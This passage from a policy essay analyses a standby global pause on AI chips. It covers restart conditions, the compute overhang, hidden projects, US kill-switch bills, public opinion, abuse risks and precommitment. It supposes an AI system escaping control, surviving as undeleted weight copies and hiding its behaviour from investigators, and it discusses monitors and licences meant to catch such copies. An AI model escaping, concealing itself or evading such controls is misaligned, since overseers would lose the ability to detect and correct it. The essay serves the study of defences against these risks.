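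Under the formula, raising the cut from 90 to 99 per cent adds only a tenth to the lost rent and doubles the time before algorithms catch up. However, governments would presumably give the last 10 per cent of chips to the most valuable work, so the harm from losing most of those would be far greater than their rent.

### Who would decide that it was over

Buterin would pause for a set length of time, whereas MIRI would pause until the field can build powerful systems safely. MIRI does not say who would judge that. Under Buterin's scheme, the three signing bodies would decide by default when the pause ends, because the chips restart when they sign again. If all three had to sign, any one of them could keep the world's chips off indefinitely by refusing.

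Governments could never confirm that every copy of the dangerous model was gone, so they could not make that the condition for ending a pause. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A long period in which inspectors detected no copy would also be weak evidence that none remained. If a running copy had a 10 per cent chance of being detected each week, it would take 22 weeks for the chance of missing it to fall below 10 per cent, and a copy stored on a disk would give no sign at all.

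The conditions should therefore test whether a restart would be safe even if copies survived:

- investigators can explain how the system escaped, and an independent team cannot repeat it;
- companies have replaced the credentials and patched the flaws that it used;
- the restarted chips carry licences or monitors that would catch a surviving copy.

A pause needs to end sooner if the alarm was false. About 8 per cent of the reviewers' alarms discussed earlier turned out to be real. If a real emergency meant an 18-month pause and investigators could expose a false alarm in four weeks, the average pause would last about ten weeks. It would cost roughly an eighth as much as an 18-month pause, so a government following the trigger rule could act on much weaker evidence. The saving depends on investigators being able to prove that an alarm was false, which could be difficult if the system hides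 its behaviour.

### The jump when the chips restart

A pause could end with a sudden leap in AI ability. If factories kept making chips at the 2026 rate, the stock would be 5.3 times as large after two years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, each chip would do nine times as much. This build-up, which researchers call an overhang, would give developers about 48 times the effective computing power they had on the day of the halt.

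Without a pause, the same growth would also have produced 48 times the power over two years. After the restart, developers would therefore return to their old path within the few months a large training run takes, skipping the intermediate models that might have revealed new dangers. If the lack of chips had slowed research gains to 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be only about 12-fold.

Governments could limit the jump by stopping chip production during the pause, at further cost, or by restarting the chips in stages. If they doubled the running share every month after a 99 per cent cut, all the chips would be running again in about seven months, with time after each step to check for problems. Buterin's signature would not allow this, because it simultaneously restarts every chip that carries the lock. Licences for individual chips would allow it, which is a good reason to prefer them for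 ending a pause, even if a uniform signature is better for starting one.

Announcing an end date also affects the jump. Companies that knew the date would have a reason to buy chips beforehand and run them as soon as the pause ended. If the end depended on conditions, hoarding would be riskier, but chip owners would have more reason to lobby for a generous reading of those conditions. Barnett expects some states to stockpile chips before a ban so that they can keep running them afterwards.

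The pressure to restart early would be intense. Owners would lose billions of dollars a week, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own AI systems to sway the public. A successful pause would also weaken the case for continuing it, because each month without an incident would make the original alarm look exaggerated. One defence would be to agree in advance on the conditions for restarting and have the signing bodies publish each month which ones remained unmet.

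### Ground lost to secret projects

Critics object that a pause would let projects that ignore it gain on those that comply, and under the offset formula this problem grows with time. If a state hid 100,000 H100-equivalents and algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years those chips could do what 900,000 could do on the day of the halt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million, so the secret project would be approaching the scale of one leading developer.

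One reply is that a secret project would be short of people and experiments as well as chips. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, and that other governments might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret programme. With so few chips, the project would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than threefold a year. It would also start far behind the companies that had stopped, which would have moved even further ahead without a pause.

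That reply is convincing for the first year but weaker after that, especially if AI agents can replace the missing researchers. Beyond a year or two, a pause would increasingly depend on inspectors finding hidden chips.

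## Whether governments would use it

Signatures, inspections and court orders all depend on governments being willing to act. A government must be willing both in quiet times, when it pays for locks and registers, and in a crisis, when it has to order a halt. It may be willing at one time and not the other. A legislature might vote for a mechanism because it costs little and pleases voters, then balk at a halt that costs chip owners nearly $5 billion a week. Conversely, the US government had no such mechanism in June 2026 but got a leading model offline in about a day.

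### What Washington has agreed to build

None of the leading bills in Congress would create a global switch. The closest ones would let someone stop a single company's system, but they differ on who. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

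Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the Senate's AI "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought the kill switch requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. One senator's objection was enough to block the bill, so this is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone.

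The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, was still in a House committee in late November. House Democrats elected its sponsor, Ted Lieu, to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, which gave him more influence. Broadband Breakfast reports that he wants the bill passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January, but Republicans control both chambers until then. Even if the bill became law on 31 December, the Department of Homeland Security would have until the end of March to write the rules.

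*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that there was almost no chance left of a law before the midterm elections. The elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a kill-switch law would need the support of at least four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

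Some Republicans are interested. Kennedy has his own bill. Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, now co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

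The harder dispute may be over state law. Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that stops states from going further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would have done roughly that for several duties, but one of its sponsors is now rewriting it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas would make it into a final law. The dispute over state law could therefore delay a kill switch for months, even though many members like the idea.

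| Measure | Who could stop what | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down its system | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A company could shut down its own model | Paul blocked the fast track in September |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | The law itself would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations | In committee in both chambers |
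| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | The law itself would stop the expansion of AI data centres | Sponsors announced it in March |
| White House accord | Nobody, though auditors would assess safety | Signed in September, voluntary |

President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It mostly consists of voluntary steps such as internal and external audits, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The accord leaves room for later regulation, but the legislative aims the White House published in March, as AP lists them, concern children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, not stopping an AI system. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats might do well to fit their proposals to those aims. That would be easier for a child-safety bill than for an emergency power.

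Congress has moved faster to keep chips away from China than to give anyone the power to turn them off. The measure closest to becoming law is the chip-tracking bill that congressional leaders agreed to put into the annual defence package. A scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese spying gave the bill much of its momentum.

Other governments have not built much more capacity for a compute pause. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that power doesn't cover the hardware. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no power to stop them. China has its own system of AI governance, and its public agreements with Washington cover talks, an incident channel and human control of military decisions.

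### What voters have asked for

Voters seem readier for restraint than their governments. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people is only about three points either way, too small to explain a majority that large.

In one midterm exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question measured how much the subject mattered to voters, but not which side they were on. It also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to escaped AI systems.

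David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI itself and that any pause has to target the chips. The ballot measures only partly support this. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports about 45 local measures on data centres, of which some 33 restrictive ones passed, and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures, of which 28 would limit building, so the totals are uncertain. A town's vote against a data centre is a planning decision, and the same town might object strongly if its hospital lost its AI software.

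In early December a new group, Irreplaceable, started a seven-figure campaign to turn the general unease into a demand to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement won wide public support and a non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives in 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze and none took place.

These polls are more relevant to building a pause mechanism than to using one. People can worry about the speed of AI without being willing to give up chatbots for a year, and no government has asked its voters whether they would accept that.

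### What the companies want

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called on the AI industry to slow down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Google's leaders among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving.

The charge of self-interest has some merit. A slowdown would protect companies that are already ahead, and the ones asking for it have kept building. But a company that thinks the race is dangerous still loses ground if it stops alone, as Washington or Beijing would, so it can sincerely want a limit on everybody while refusing to go first. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. The accord that Trump and the companies signed relies on promises that a company can withdraw when competition gets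 harder, which would be little use in an emergency.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has more practical influence over a standby pause than any of them, because his company would have to put the lock into most of the chips. Nvidia has ruled out kill switches. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* describes Huang as having played an outsized role in shaping White House policy on AI and China. When Huang resigned in November during the spying scandal, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it did after 11 days.

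### Would this president press it?

Trump has publicly rejected an AI slowdown. Two days after the executives' appeal, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he described the people asking for a slowdown as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation" of superintelligence, but added that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

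Trump's government has used strong export controls on AI twice this year, in the June order against Anthropic's models and the November rule on chips in foreign data centres. Both times, officials were trying to keep a capability away from foreigners, which fits the idea of a race that America has to win. A global pause would mostly affect American companies' chips, and AP notes that Trump also regards the industry as an engine of the stock market. The June order is good evidence that his government can act fast, but it gives little reason to expect action against the American lead.

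Officials would also have to recognise the emergency. In November, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed on a Thursday, flights were halted nationwide on the Friday, and online banking failed at several large banks on the Monday. On Fox News that evening, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed superintelligence, saying "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*).

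Mullin was relying on one unnamed contact in the technology industry, whom he had spoken to about three hours earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). His cyber-security agency had told him that the incidents were unrelated and it saw no sign of an attack. Transport officials attributed the halt in flights to a network upgrade, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents.

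The Kill Switch Act would give its emergency power to the person in Mullin's job, acting through that same agency. Mullin named no program, so he had nothing to shut down. But within an afternoon, he and his technical staff had reached opposite conclusions about whether AI was to blame. In a real emergency, the analysts could just as easily be the worried ones while the secretary trusts a friend's reassurances.

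### The danger of abuse

Anyone who could get control of a switch over the world's chips would be tempted to misuse it. A government could use it to punish a company it disliked, or threaten to use it during a trade dispute. Companies could report a competitor's product as dangerous. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials before the June order, and whatever their motives, the result was that a rival's best model was unavailable for more than two weeks.

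Defenders of a pause mechanism can reply that the June order was issued without one, under a law poorly suited to the purpose. The Kill Switch Act would at least specify the grounds for an order, require the Secretary to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and let the company go to court. A government that wants to abuse its power already has ways to do so, and a statute could limit them.

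That reply works for an order against one American company but is weaker for a global switch, which would create a power that nobody has now. Buterin's answer is the uniform signature, which nobody could aim at a single rival. He raises the same concern in his recent essay against letting one "safe" company halt its competitors. EconoTimes reports his warning that such a plan would leave advanced AI under a narrow coalition of executives, policymakers and national authorities. He also expects that if several laboratories tried it, each would see the others as the danger.

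Someone who wants everything to stop, or who threatens to stop it for a ransom, can still abuse a uniform switch. Protections against abuse, such as consultation, multiple signatures and court review, usually slow down honest officials as much as dishonest ones. Kennedy's bill avoids government abuse by leaving the switch with the companies, but they would lose the most money from using it.

### A reason to drive faster

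Another objection is that even if the switch would be used honestly, people who believe they can rely on it will take risks they would otherwise avoid. Governments might approve larger models, and companies might skip precautions, in the belief that someone could always turn everything off.

If a halt would work in 30 per cent of emergencies, but having the switch made emergencies 43 per cent more likely, the two effects would cancel out, since 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1. A switch that worked 90 per cent of the time would still be worth having unless it made emergencies ten times as likely. The objection that having a switch makes emergencies more likely is therefore strongest against an unreliable switch that people think is reliable. Governments would probably have a switch like that in the first few years, when only new chips carried locks and nobody had tested the chain of decisions.

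According to Srugim, Buterin presents agreed triggers for a slowdown as a compromise between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrain it, with development continuing as usual until a trigger is met. A company could take this as permission to keep developing AI until then.

Companies are already racing without a way to halt, and the president thinks the race has to be won, so a half-built pause mechanism would probably not make them much more confident. Drills would also reduce complacency. If governments rehearsed a halt every year and published how long it took and which data centres failed to respond, few people would overestimate how well the mechanism worked. An untested mechanism would be much more likely to create false confidence.

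### Stopping now

MIRI argues against relying on a standby pause because people would use it too late, whereas a pause that begins now does not depend on a warning. The middle case, in which 26.5 days pass between the first sign and the halt, strongly supports that argument.

Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations until a federal review process was working. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bills' limit is ten times the one in MIRI's draft agreement. Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and told the Senate in early December that AI development should count as a national emergency.

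In late 2025 Sanders called for a stop to the construction of large AI data centres. Buterin replied on X on 17 December that the ability to pause would be more useful, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). Buterin also wanted any policy to separate enormous clusters from consumer hardware, and Basu reports that he saw limits on the largest sites as a safer way to slow AI without holding back small projects. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Sanders's office, announced a bill the following March.

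A freeze on building data centres would not affect those that already exist. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay critical of the moratorium bill, argues that companies would keep existing sites running and spend the money saved on construction on better research or on power supplies for later. It estimates that a year-long freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months and would not slow China.

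When Buterin came to support slower building in November 2026, he used nearly the same fact as a reason for it. He argued that if the delay is short, little is lost by slowing down, and people still gain time to strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and biological risks. Most science would hardly be affected, because things other than AI hold it back. His case did not rely on the risk of extinction, and he thought that even if he was wrong, the mistake would be no worse than ten or more others in politics, as Frances reports.

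The critic and Buterin agree that the delay would be short but disagree about how useful it would be. That depends on whether the important work to do during the delay is patching software or learning to control a powerful AI.

The choice between pausing now and preparing a standby pause also depends on what governments would accept. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments have a 30 per cent chance of building a standby mechanism, the alarm then has a 50 per cent chance of coming early enough, and there is a 40 per cent chance that governments act on it and the halt holds. The standby plan would have a 6 per cent chance of success. If an immediate global pause had a 5 per cent chance of happening and an 80 per cent chance of then holding, it would have a 4 per cent chance of success. A change in public mood that doubled the chance of an immediate pause would make it the more likely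 of the two to succeed. MIRI doubts that the alarm would come early enough, while Buterin doubts that the world will stop without one.

Governments could adopt both plans. The same chip register would serve either one, and Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. The plans conflict in one way, because locks would spread more slowly if companies built fewer data centres.

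### Promising in advance

An official facing a doubtful alarm has personal reasons to wait. Everyone would see the damage from a needless halt and know who had ordered it. If the official waited and the alarm proved real, he or she could at least say that the evidence had been weak.

Suppose an official receives an alarm that has an 8 per cent chance of being real. Ordering a needless halt would bring the official 10 points of blame, and ignoring a real alarm would bring 50. The expected blame is then 9.2 points for halting and 4 for waiting, so an official trying to avoid blame would wait, even if the danger to the public would justify a halt.

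Now suppose a law passed years earlier stops the chips when a listed event occurs, unless the official overrides it. People would mostly blame the law for a needless halt, so the official would get only 2 points of blame. Overriding a correct alarm would be unforgivable and bring 100 points. The official's expected blame is 1.8 points for letting the halt go ahead and 8 for overriding it. The evidence is the same, but the official now has a reason to let the chips stop.

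The US Congress has used this device to close military bases. No member wanted to vote to close a base at home, so under a 1990 law an independent commission drew up a list, which the president accepted or rejected as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to stop them. This process led to four rounds of closures between 1991 and 2005.

Governments might abandon an automatic pause when it came due, as Congress did with Medicare payment cuts. A 1997 law cut doctors' fees automatically whenever spending rose past a target. From 2003 Congress passed 17 laws to postpone the cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Doctors were well organised, the cuts would have hurt them immediately, and Congress needed only an ordinary vote to undo its commitment. AI companies would lobby at least as hard, with far more money at stake. A hardware lock would be harder to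 undo than a statute, because Congress cannot change chips already in data centres by passing a law. Governments could still pressure the bodies that sign the licences, so the commitment would hold better if several rival governments all had to agree to drop it.

Whether governments would promise to pause compute depends partly on the triggers. They would hesitate over two that Buterin suggests, a pandemic and a jump in unemployment, because a halt during a pandemic could take away tools that vaccine researchers were using, and unemployment rises for many reasons besides AI. Governments would more readily agree to a short list of events that outsiders can verify, such as a model's weights turning up on unauthorized servers, and would find it harder to explain those events away afterwards.

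Trump's position is the opposite of precommitment. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that he replied to the September appeal by saying all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", which leaves every decision to one person when a crisis comes. Leaders generally dislike giving up the freedom to decide in the moment, and they are most likely to do it while nobody knows whose system will escape or which party will be in office.

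Governments may also wait for a disaster to persuade them. Garekar thinks major AI safety laws and global cooperation are unlikely before serious incidents, and Aroneanu predicts that when resistance to regulation breaks, it will break suddenly. Legislators can pass a law within days of a shock, but they can't get the chips ready any faster. Within weeks, a frightened government could arrange only an improvised halt through the five big cloud companies.
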